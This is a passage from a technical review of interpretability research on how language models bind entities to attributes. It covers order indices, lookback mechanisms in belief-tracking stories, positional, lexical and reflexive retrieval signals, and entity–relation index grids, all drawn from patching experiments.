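Filler does less harm than an extra clause or extra boxes. This would make sense if the model counts pairs from the start, because an extra pair raises the number of every later pair by one, and the model then answers with a different object from the one the test expects. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the links between objects and boxes from the beginning of the text and also keeps track of what each link means. The result for "is not in" supports the idea that it tracks meaning. But the highest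 figure in the table is only 38%, so the copied place often failed to determine the answer.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

The value fetchers use information at one token to find matching information at another. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes this as a general pattern, the *lookback*, in which a *pointer* at a later token matches an *address* at an earlier one. Both are copies of the same reference, such as an order index. The model stores other information, the *payload*, beside the address and fetches it when the pointer and address match.

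An attention head computes its query from the pointer at the later token and its key from the address at the earlier token. The pointer and address need not be identical, as long as the head's learned maps turn them into a query and key with a high dot product. This suits a model that reads a story before the question, because it can store each fact under an address without working out in advance every answer it might need.

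The paper tests the idea on short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model must answer what Bob believes the bottle contains. If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, the instructions call for the answer "unknown".

The researchers propose that the model answers with two lookbacks. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get the index for first place, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get the index for second place.

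In the *binding lookback*, the model copies the indices of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they form an address. The payload is the beer's own index, in effect "the first drink". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their indices to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so the last token receives the payload.

In the *answer lookback*, "the first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the index at the token "beer", and this time the payload is the word "beer" itself.

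### Testing each step of the story

The best evidence that the model fetches an index first and then the word comes from patching the last token in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Suppose the original question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". A second story puts Carla before Bob and replaces the drinks, and its answer is "tea", the first drink in that story. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second story into the first, one layer at a time.

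Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the original story, so the activation must have carried the drink's place in the order and not yet the word. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. It seems to switch from the place to the word between layers 52 and 56.

Two other tests concern the binding lookback. In one, the researchers swapped the two sentences about Bob and Carla without changing any names, objects or drinks. They then replaced the activation at each drink with the activation of the same drink in the reordered story. Each drink stayed the same, but its address and index now came from the other place in the order. Doing this between about layers 33 and 38 switched the answer to the other drink.

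The other test replaced the activations at the characters and objects with ones from a story in the opposite order. When the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed, the answer switched in layers 20 to 34. When they let the model recompute them, the answer did not switch, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. Feng and Steinhardt's label exchanges cancelled out in the same way when they exchanged the labels of both the entities and the attributes.

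### When one character sees another

The harder stories also say that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should now believe that the cup contains coffee. The proposed explanation is a further lookback, the *visibility lookback*. The model forms a reference for this relation at the sentence about who sees whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another is carried to the later tokens, which use it as a pointer to fetch information about the observed character.

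To test this, the researchers took a story in which the character asked about can't see the other character, and inserted activations from a story in which they can. They counted how often the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Replacing activations only at the sentence about seeing changed the answer this way in layers 10 to 23, and replacing them only at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did. A lookback would produce this gap, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two copies unmatched.

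It is less clear what the visibility lookback fetches. The results of blocking attention from the second sentence about seeing to earlier sentences suggest that it fetches the observed character's order index, but stories with two characters are not enough to establish this.

The main tests gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some also worked on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories, and in similar layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But the directions that carried the information in BigToM differed from those in the simple stories, so if these are order indices, the model does not use one fixed vector for "first" in every kind of text. All of these results describe how models succeed, because the researchers analysed only models that were right more than 80% of the time, and only stories that those models answered correctly. Smaller models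 often failed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 35% on the stories in which nobody sees anybody.

### Why the position test does not rule out order

Feng and Steinhardt's position test is consistent with an order index, because an index already written into the activations would survive the change of position. The test rules out only a search by current position. Dai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about position by adding filler and interjections.

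The remaining disagreement is about whether the label means anything beyond being different from the others. The line from first to seventh place, the misses by one, and the effect of an extra pair at the start of the list all favour an order index. But Feng and Steinhardt built labels that correspond to no place in the order, and the model could use them as long as they were far enough apart. This isn't strong evidence against an order index, because a continuous scale also has values between and beyond the ones a text uses. It does suggest that retrieval only requires two labels to match, whatever they mean. Both views could be partly right if the model assigns labels by counting and afterwards only compares them.

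In most of the texts so far, the first person goes with the first food, so the order of the items matches the binding between them. Separating the two requires a text in which they differ, such as "Tim and Joe sat down to eat. Joe had ale and Tim had tea", where tea is the second food but belongs to the first person. An experimenter could copy the activation at "tea" over the one at "jam" in "Ann and Pete sat down to eat. Ann had pie and Pete had jam". If the activation carries the place of the food or its clause, the model should connect the tea with Pete. If it carries the label that Tim received when he first appeared, the model should connect the tea with Ann.

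Dai and colleagues partly separated the order of the objects from the order of the boxes by putting seven objects in two, three or five boxes, so that an object and its box could have different numbers. Distance along the order direction still helped to identify which object was in which box. But the objects still followed the order of the boxes, so their results can't show what happens when a later object is in an earlier box.

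Even a crossed text would not distinguish an arbitrary label from Tim's own order index, since the model could copy either one from Tim to the tea. To tell them apart, the experimenter could swap Ann's and Pete's labels, then ask what Ann had and whom the text mentioned first. If both answers change, the label records order and the model can use it that way. If only the answer about food changes, the label works as an arbitrary tag, even if the model originally assigned it by counting.

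### Short lists and weak control

Most of the lookback experiments use two characters, two objects and two drinks. The only indices are then "first" and "second", and any two distinct labels assigned in that order would give the same results. The researchers also found the expected pattern with three of each in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but they tested this only on stories in which no character sees another. With three characters, none of their three models could reliably solve the stories in which one character sees another.

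Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that at seven pairs the order account has low faithfulness, meaning it often fails to predict what the model does after an intervention. Prakash and colleagues use the same word for the share of the model's accuracy that their 72 heads preserve, which was 100%. These results are compatible because the heads can be sufficient for the task even if a place in the order is only part of what they carry. In the tests with altered prompts, the copied place determined at most 38% of the answers. That figure may understate the role of order, because these tests changed only some of the transmitter heads and could have left the original place intact elsewhere. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the order signal blurs in the middle of a list and the model also relies on other signals.

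## The third view: three retrieval signals work together

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models use the order of mention, but argue that order is enough only in short lists. They propose that in longer lists, the prompt's last token collects three kinds of information about where to find the answer. A simple example prompt is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?"

- The *positional mechanism* records that the question is about the second clause, and retrieves the food from the second clause.
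- The *lexical mechanism* records the word "Ann", and retrieves the food from the clause that contains Ann.
- The *reflexive mechanism* records a pointer to "pie" itself, and retrieves "pie" if it is in the text.

The positional mechanism is the order index described in the previous section. The lexical mechanism, probably the one most people would guess first, requires the token "pie" to carry a copy of Ann's name. In Feng and Steinhardt's patching tests, the model could answer without such a copy, but their contexts had only two pairs, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues also expect order to be enough in that case.

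### Why a model would need a pointer to the answer

Information flows only from left to right, so "Ann" can't carry the later word "pie", and a lexical search can't answer "Who loves pie?" The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer instead. This looks roundabout, since a model that can already point to the answer seems to have found it. The pointer works in three steps.

1. As the model reads "Ann loves pie", it copies a pointer from "Ann" to "pie". The pointer leads back to "Ann".
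2. At "pie" in the question, the model looks back to the earlier "pie" and picks up the pointer.
3. The last token receives the pointer, uses it to find "Ann", and retrieves the name.

For "What does Ann love?", by contrast, a lexical search can work, but the earlier "Ann" can't hold a pointer to a food that the model has not yet read. We should therefore expect the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its clause and the lexical mechanism when it comes last.

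Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for the extra step by blocking attention in gemma-2-2b-it, on prompts such as "The toy is in box B". When the question named the box and asked for the object, they stopped the box's letter in the question from attending to the same letter in the list and to the token after it in layers 8 to 12, which cut accuracy to 6%. When the question named the object and asked for the box, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked the named object's attention to every object and box in the list, in all layers. The word in the question is apparently enough to start a lexical search, but the model has to fetch a pointer from the list.

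The drop to 6% may come from losing the order index as well as the pointer. In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues' position detector heads use the same route to pick up a box's place in the order, so blocking that route could remove both.

### Prompts on which the three mechanisms disagree

All three mechanisms lead to the same answer in an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same names and foods appear in different combinations.

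| Clause | Original prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They patch the last token's activation from the source prompt into the original prompt. The model then answers from the original list, but with the source prompt's information about which item to retrieve.

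If that information is "second clause", the model should answer "jam", which is the food in the second clause of the original. If it is the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. If it is a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". And if the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

In this example, "pie" is in the second clause of the source prompt and the third clause of the original. A pointer that finds it in both must therefore pick it out by something other than its position, most likely the word's identity.

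The experiments used the same design with up to 20 entity groups, and let each mechanism point to any group in the list. In most tasks, each group has three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question gives two of them and asks for the third. For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last layer at which the copied activation did not yet contain the answer.

### Order works at the ends of a list and blurs in the middle

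With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost on its own when the patched activation pointed to the first or last group. When the activation pointed to the middle of the list, only about 20% of answers came from exactly the group that order predicts, so the share of positional answers forms a U-shaped curve across the list.

The 20% figure understates the importance of order in the middle. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions, and these mostly came from groups close to the one predicted by order. The activations seem to encode position only approximately, for example as "around tenth" instead of "tenth".

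As the left-to-right argument predicts, the reflexive mechanism contributed more when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical mechanism contributed more when it asked for the last. For the middle item, which has one neighbour on each side, the model used both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in all nine models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested every model on two tasks, and tested gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it on all ten tasks. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was more effective in larger models.

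They also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 groups. As they added groups, the positional mechanism stayed effective at both ends of the list but got worse in the middle. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so they padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to make all the prompts equally long. The results stayed close to those without padding, which suggests that the number of groups matters more here than the number of tokens. Probes showed a similar pattern in the activations, which were separable for the first and last groups but overlapped for the middle ones.

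Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found the same U without deciding in advance to sort the prompts by place. They asked gemma-2-2b-it about lists of ten groups, which it answered correctly more than 98% of the time, and patched its activations between pairs of prompts in both directions. In only 24% of pairs did both patches produce the answer that order predicts. They then searched for a large set of prompts in which both patches did so for almost every pair. These prompts were mostly about the first three groups or the last one, and the rest were mostly about the fourth to the ninth. The U is therefore lopsided, with three reliable places at the start and one at the end. Geiger is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.

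### How the signals affect one another

Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked at the logits for all 20 candidate answers to see how the three mechanisms combine. In one test, they kept the positional mechanism pointed at the sixth group and the reflexive one at the fourteenth, and moved the lexical one along the list. The logits had a broad hump around the sixth group and a sharp spike at each group the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to.

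The lexical spike grew and the positional hump shrank when the two were close together, but neither affected the other when they were far apart. The lexical spike shrank when it was close to the reflexive spike. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this pattern "competitive synergy".

In normal use, the broad positional signal could narrow the search to a neighbourhood of groups, while the sharper lexical or reflexive signal picks out one group within it. A further test made the positional mechanism agree with the reflexive one for questions about the first item, and with the lexical one for questions about the last. The model consistently gave the answer on which the two mechanisms agreed.

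### Is it a pointer or the answer?

A weakness of the paired prompts is that the reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the correct answer to the source prompt. If the patched activation already contained the answer, the model would output "pie" without following any pointer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source prompt so that its answer did not appear in the original prompt. Suppose Ann loves cod in the source prompt, and the original prompt doesn't mention cod. A finished answer would still make the model say "cod", but a pointer would not, because the original prompt contains no "cod" for the model to retrieve.

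When they patched at the usual layer in gemma-2-2b-it, the model did not give the absent answer. To test whether the model simply avoids answers that are not in the text, they repeated the patch one layer later, where the model has already retrieved the answer. There the model did give the absent answer, so a general tendency to avoid such answers does not explain the first result.

They confirmed the result by leaving the answer in the text and preventing the last token from attending to it. At the usual layer, the model could no longer follow the pointer, but one layer later, blocking attention made no difference. Both tests support the claim that the activation holds something the model must still look up, even if that something is closely tied to the answer's identity.

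### One formula for the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote down a formula that predicts the score of each candidate answer from the three groups that the mechanisms point to:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Yᵢ is the score of the candidate in group *i*, and i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N(i | i_P, σ²) is the height at *i* of a normal (Gaussian) curve centred on i_P with standard deviation σ. The "one-hot" term 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for group i_L and 0 for every other group. The weights w_lex and w_ref can vary with position in the list. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

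The width of the curve also depends on the place in the list, which has *n* groups:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

This lets the curve be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle.

We can apply the formula to the prompts about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim, where i_L = 1, i_P = 2 and i_R = 3. We made up the values w_pos = 10, w_lex = 2, w_ref = 1 and σ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Candidate | Positional term | Lexical term | Reflexive term | Score | Probability |
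|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 2.42 | 2 | 0 | 4.42 | 0.49 |
| jam | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 0.32 |
| pie | 2.42 | 0 | 1 | 3.42 | 0.18 |
| tea | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The positional term is larger for jam, but the curve is wide enough to give ale a good part of the same support, and the lexical term puts ale ahead. If we reduce σ to 0.5 and keep the other weights fixed, jam's positional term rises to 7.98 and ale's falls to 1.08, which gives jam a probability of 0.99. Changing the width of the positional curve can therefore change which mechanism determines the answer, even if the strengths of the other two stay the same.

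### How well the formula fits

To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups and patched 150 prompts for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They averaged the model's probabilities for each combination, fitted the weights to 70% of the combinations, and divided the rest between validation and testing. They measured fit by subtracting the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 1, so identical probability distributions score 1 and distributions that don't overlap score 0.

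The table gives the results for gemma-2-2b-it on the task about musicians, depending on which item in the group the question asks for.

| Version of the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
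| All three terms, but position picks exactly one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Positional curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, picking exactly one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full formula scores 0.95, order alone scores 0.44, and a uniform guess scores 0.50. The ablations are also consistent with the left-to-right argument, since the lexical term hardly matters when the answer is the first item and the reflexive term hardly matters when it is the last.

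The comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 understates a little how well order alone can predict the model's answers, though. The version that scores 0.44 puts all its probability on a single group, and this measure scores such a prediction very low when the model's answers are spread out, sometimes below a uniform guess. An order-only version that spreads its probability over nearby groups averages about 0.76. More than half of the improvement over the older view therefore comes from describing order more accurately, and the rest comes from adding the lexical and reflexive terms.

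The blurred order signal explains more of the behaviour of qwen2.5-7b-it than of gemma-2-2b-it. The full formula fits qwen2.5-7b-it nearly as well, scoring 0.92 to 0.94 on the same task. But for questions about the first item, dropping the reflexive term lowers the score only to 0.86, compared with 0.69 in gemma-2-2b-it.

A good fit here means that the formula predicts how a model resolves conflicts between the mechanisms. At least two of the mechanisms disagree in nearly all of the 8,000 combinations, which would not happen in an ordinary prompt. The formula also leaves out part of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. It adds the three terms together, so a lexical spike close to the positional hump gets taller, but nothing in the formula makes the hump shrink. The formula is fitted to the model's outputs, so it doesn't show which components of the model produce each term.

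### Filler text and varied wording

In the prompts so far, the groups follow one another directly and all have the same wording. To get closer to ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contain nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of filler after each group. They ran this test on gemma-2-2b-it with the task about boxes, and the longest prompts were about 10,000 tokens long.

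The mixture stayed much the same as filler text expanded the prompts to about ten times their original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and a slightly larger share of answers fell at or near the place given by order. But order also became a less precise signal. At 10,000 tokens, the positional mechanism had almost no effect in the first half of the list, except on the first group, and worked better in the second half.

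Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination of a weaker lexical mechanism and a noisier positional one might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and one task. The filler is also easy to ignore, whereas a real document would put other people and objects between the groups, and the model would have to track those too.

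Another test used wording chosen at random for each group from 12 variants, such as "is stored in box" and "ended up in box". The mixture did not change noticeably in either gemma-2-2b-it or qwen2.5-7b-it, so the results do not depend on repeating one exact sentence.

### The mixture differs between models

Because their nine models behaved so similarly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggested that the mixture might be a universal strategy. But all nine apply rotary position embeddings in every layer, and many newer models don't. In some newer models, certain layers attend only to nearby tokens and use rotary embeddings, while the layers that attend to the whole text have no position embeddings.

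In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, using lists of 20 groups and counting only answers that matched one of the three predictions. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that use rotary embeddings the same way in every layer, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine models that vary the embeddings between layers. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. All three mechanisms appear in both kinds of model, but in different proportions.

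They may not carry over between tasks either. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test on Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 and found the lexical mechanism 1.2 to 1.8 times as strong as the positional one. Enouen and Galhotra found that the positional mechanism is the strongest in Qwen 2.5 and 3. The choice of tasks could explain the difference, since Enouen and Galhotra averaged over 29 tasks and report that the task about boxes strongly favours the lexical mechanism.

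Buzeta and colleagues also found that training can change the mix of signals a single model uses. They trained a small transformer on texts that describe up to eight coloured shapes, and it relied almost entirely on order. After they trained it further on pictures of the shapes, it mostly matched content instead, even when they gave it the task in text again. They suggest this happened because a shape can be anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help the model find the answer.

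### Where the signals are and how the model writes them

The patching tests replace the whole activation at the last token and show how a model uses it. *Mixing Mechanisms* provides less evidence about how the model produces that activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exchanged activations at the items in the list and found that gemma-2-2b-it uses the positional and lexical information stored there in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive information in layers 6 to 12. The earlier range makes sense for reflexive information because it is a pointer, which the model must fetch from the list when processing the question before it can follow it. They did not determine which attention heads write this information or how.

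*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* provides evidence for the matching step from inside heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B that attend to the correct box in a list of nine. It found that two or three dimensions of the queries and keys encode order, and another nine or ten encode the identity of the named object. Swapping either kind of information between the correct box and another one moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Order and identity did not account for the whole attention score, so these heads must also respond to something else.

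If all the places in a list have to share only two or three dimensions, neighbouring places will lie closer together as the list grows. This could be one source of the blur in the middle.

Rotary embeddings could be another. They rotate different parts of each query and key at different speeds. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) reports that heads that follow content mostly use the slow rotations, and heads that follow position use faster ones. When the researchers gave a model with one attention head a purely positional task and only slow rotations, its accuracy tended to form a U. Full-sized models show a similar U, but a one-head model lacks most of what could cause it there.

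Enouen and Galhotra tested how well models form the order index, using small models that differed only in their attention and position embeddings. In the standard design, a probe at the answer tokens identified the position in a list of 20 with 95% accuracy. In a design with rotary embeddings only in the layers with a short attention span, accuracy fell to 83%, and positional answers became about half as common relative to the others. A probe for each box's object was about 99% accurate in both designs.

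Enouen and Galhotra conclude that models rely less on order when the order index is harder to form. This may be right, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the standard design, the probe identified the list items' positions with 95% accuracy, yet only 18% of the patched answers followed order. Either the position information becomes less precise by the time it reaches the last token, or the model has learned to give it little weight.

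In all of the prompts behind the three-part account, each name and each object also belongs to only one group, which makes retrieval easier. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Ann hates ale", a search for Ann's name finds both pie and ale, and so does a search for her index. To answer what Ann hates, the model also has to keep track of whether she loves or hates each one.

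## The fourth view: bindings are indexed by entity and by relation

Suppose a text says that Ann was born in Rome, lives in Oslo and works as a nurse. A label that stands only for Ann doesn't show which city she lives in.

Dai and colleagues described a single order index in 2024. In a paper presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in July 2026, they propose that an attribute carries two indices. The *entity index* records which entity the attribute belongs to, and the *relation index* records how the attribute relates to that entity. Both indices follow the order in which the text introduces the entities and relations, and each pair of indices defines a *cell*. If the text goes on to say that Pete was born in Lima, lives in Cairo and works as a judge, the cells form a grid.

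| | Relation 1 (born in) | Relation 2 (lives in) | Relation 3 (works as) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Ann) | Rome | Oslo | nurse |
| Entity 2 (Pete) | Lima | Cairo | judge |

Their prompts give one worked example instead of naming the relation, and leave the second half of the comparison open, as in "given like Ann to Oslo, Pete to". On their account, the model answers in four steps.

1. At "Oslo" in the worked example, it picks up relation index 2.
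2. At "Pete", it picks up entity index 2.
3. The last token receives both indices, which together specify the cell (2, 2).
4. The model looks in the context for the attribute with these indices and finds "Cairo".

A direct question such as "Where does Pete live?" repeats words from the text, so the model could answer by finding those words and copying what follows them. The worked example prevents this shortcut, so the main experiments don't show how much a model relies on the grid when the shortcut is available, as it is in most ordinary questions.

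### Finding the grid in the activations

Dai and colleagues generated 1,000 short stories in each of five domains, such as cities people have lived in and countries that make or ban a product. They filled in templates and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as stories. Each story has three entities with four relations each, for a total of twelve attributes.

To find the indices, they used *partial least squares*. Unlike principal component analysis, which does not use labels, partial least squares finds directions along which the activations vary together with chosen labels, here the two indices. It then predicts the labels from an activation's coordinates along those directions. The measure of fit is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

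In both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20. When Dai and colleagues plotted the attributes along the first two directions, one direction separated the entities and the other the relations.

In these texts, the seventh attribute is usually the second entity's third relation, so a simple count of attributes could produce the same fit. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote 13 patterns that leave different cells empty. In one, the first person has a birthplace and a home, the second has a loved and a disliked city, and the third has a birthplace and a disliked city. R² stayed at around 0.95 for all 13, but within a single pattern, an attribute's place in the list still largely determines its cell. A projection fitted to one pattern also usually worked on the others, which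 is better evidence. The exceptions involved the three simplest patterns, in which each relation occurs only once, so the relation index alone identifies the attribute.

### Moving one attribute, or one index

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved the activation of each attribute in 50 texts towards 10,000 points spread over the plane. At each point they recorded the attribute's logit on the question it correctly answered. The logit was highest in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. A few cells were missing from the two-dimensional maps, apparently because they overlap without a third dimension to separate them.

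This shows that "Cairo" must be in the right cell for the model to answer with it, but not that moving "Cairo" into the cell for Ann's home makes it the answer to a question about Ann. Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps tested that kind of exchange, though only for a single label.

A second experiment changed one index at a time. In one example, a table is manufactured in Australia, and a brush is manufactured in China and designed in France. Given "table to Australia, brush to", the model should answer "China". Raising the relation index at "Australia" from 1 to 2 should change the question to one about design, so the model should answer "France". Dai and colleagues made this kind of change at the worked example, raised the entity index at the named entity, and changed either index at the last token. In every case, the logit of the original answer fell and that of the answer expected after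 the edit rose. This is good evidence that the model can use the two indices separately. It is less clear how completely they control the answer, because the researchers reported changes in logits, not how often the answer switched, and searched for the edit strength that worked best.

Editing random directions as a control barely changed accuracy, so not every edit of this kind breaks the model. But a random direction among 4,096 dimensions probably carries little that the model uses, so a stricter control would have edited directions that carry other information about the text.

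Tables give a more natural example of a grid. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a language model reading a table represents row number and column number separately, and *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) finds across 16 models that the middle layers locate the cells a question is about. Models' errors also suggest that they use two coordinates to find a cell. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 256-cell tables written out either row by row or column by column. When models answered wrongly, they tended to get the row right and the column wrong in the first format, and the reverse in the second.

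### Does the relation index record order or meaning?

One of the paper's own experiments casts doubt on the idea that the relation index records only the order in which the text introduces relations. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. If the index recorded only order, the four roles should be spread out in the subspace from first to fourth. Instead, coach and editor lay close together, and so did guard and student. The researchers conclude that the subspace also encodes meaning.

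The order account could still be right if the model treats "works as" and "serves as" as one relation. Both jobs should then get index 1, and the two disliked jobs should get index 2. Alternatively, the direction may respond to dislike itself. The disliked job has index 4 in the texts used to fit the projection, so this explanation predicts that "guard" will lie near 4, while the order account predicts that it will lie near 2. The paper reports how similar the four jobs are to one another, but this doesn't determine where they lie.

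Another experiment shuffled the order of the relations for the second and third entities but not the first. A text might introduce Ross's birthplace before his home, then mention the city Eric loves before the one where he was born. Projections fitted to the original texts still predicted the indices in the shuffled texts, and projections fitted to the shuffled texts predicted those in the originals, with R² around 0.8. The index for a birthplace therefore doesn't depend on where it appears in Eric's sentence. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the index reflects the order in which the text first introduces the relations. But an index that encoded the meaning "birthplace" would give the same result, because the samples they print for each domain always first introduce the relations in the same order. Distinguishing these explanations would require texts that sometimes introduce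 the home first and sometimes the birthplace.

A grid doesn't need order indices at all. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer trained from scratch to look up facts about entities and relations. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a participant's write-up of what appears to be the same project, gives the formula the network learned for the address of each fact:

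address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u(entity) + v(relation)

Here μ is a vector common to all addresses, and u and v are vectors for the particular entity and relation. The sum explains 99.8% of the variation among 1,000 entity–relation pairs. When the researchers moved the address of the right fact onto a wrong one and corrupted the original, the network output the wrong fact. The coordinates identify the entity and the relation, not their places in an order. The network is tiny and its task artificial, but the result shows that training can produce such a grid, and that a grid alone is not evidence of counting.

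### Reading one domain with another domain's projection

A projection fitted to cities only partly recovers the indices in texts about jobs, though it should recover them fully if every text used the same binding space. In a short version of the paper from March 2026, Dai and colleagues report that R² between domains is typically 0.45 to 0.8, which they call moderate.

They suggest that an activation is the sum of a part for the index and a part for the domain, and that the directions of the two parts overlap. Suppose city attributes with relation index *k* have the activation (*k*, 0), so a projection fitted to cities returns the first number. If the jobs domain adds (2, 2), a job with index 1 has the activation (3, 2), and the projection returns 3. Subtracting (2, 2) first gives the correct index. Even a shift of half a step in every prediction lowers R² from 1 to 0.8 if indices 1 to 4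 are equally common.

Dai and colleagues estimated such corrections, which they call *translation vectors*, and R² between domains improved. They conclude that consistent translations relate the subspaces of different domains, and that there is no single global subspace.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the formula uses a separate translation vector for each cell, calculated by subtracting the cell's average activation in one domain from its average in the other. Adding this vector moves the cell's average exactly onto its counterpart, no matter how differently the two grids are arranged. Choosing the right vector also requires already knowing the cell that the projection is supposed to find. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may contain some index information, since for some pairs of domains the vector alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected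 activations did. A stricter test would estimate one vector from some of the cells and apply it to the rest.

Better evidence for shared structure comes from Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, who studies the last token of the prompt and models it as

state = context offset + address of the fact + small error

Switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second should then change the state by the same vector in every text, because the offset cancels. Zhou estimated these vectors on texts about who eats what, then added them to the state in texts about other relations, such as owning animals or visiting cities. With only its length adjusted, adding a vector from the eating texts made the model select the intended fact almost as often (within five percentage points) as adding one estimated on the new relation.

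This would also explain why Feng and Steinhardt could transfer labels between tasks. They transferred differences between labels, and any constant offset cancels when one label is subtracted from another. Models may therefore share directions for binding across subjects without placing every subject's bindings in the same region of activation space. A read-out that works across all subjects would have to correct for the region, but an edit that adds a difference might not.

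### A grid, or a single count of facts

Zhou also disagrees with the grid account about how a question leads the model to a fact. In Zhou's account, the model finds the fact by a single number, its order of mention. In "Ann eats the pie. Ann carries the jam. Pete eats the cod. Pete carries the ale," the cod is in cell (2, 1) on the grid account and in fact 3 on Zhou's.

Reordering the facts distinguishes the two. In the text "Ann eats the pie. Pete carries the ale. Ann carries the jam. Pete eats the cod.", people and relations first appear in the same order as before, so the cod stays in cell (2, 1), but it is now in fact 4. If the model uses a grid, a vector that in the original order changed the question from what Ann eats to what Pete eats should still work in the new order.

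Zhou tested this order and one other in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across both orders, the original vectors for changing the person produced the intended answer in only 9.0% of cases, while vectors chosen by the new order of the facts did so in 69.7%. Each order supplied half the cases, so the original vectors worked at most 18% of the time in the order that leaves the cells unchanged.

A simple grid also implies that the vectors for changing the person and changing the relation should add up to the vector for changing both. In the same model, their sum produced the intended answer in 43.8% of cases, compared with 68.5% for a vector estimated on the joint change. A pure count of facts doesn't fit perfectly either. The direction it predicts for the difference between the sum and the joint vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the measured direction, where 1 would be a perfect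 match.

These results concern the last token after a direct question, while most of the evidence for the grid comes from attribute tokens. The token "cod" could carry both an entity index and a relation index even if the last token points to a whole fact. Some conflict remains, because Dai and colleagues also steered each index at the last token. Their prompts included worked examples, which may lead the model to retrieve answers differently. Running Zhou's rearranged texts with those prompts would test this directly.

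### What the grid account leaves out

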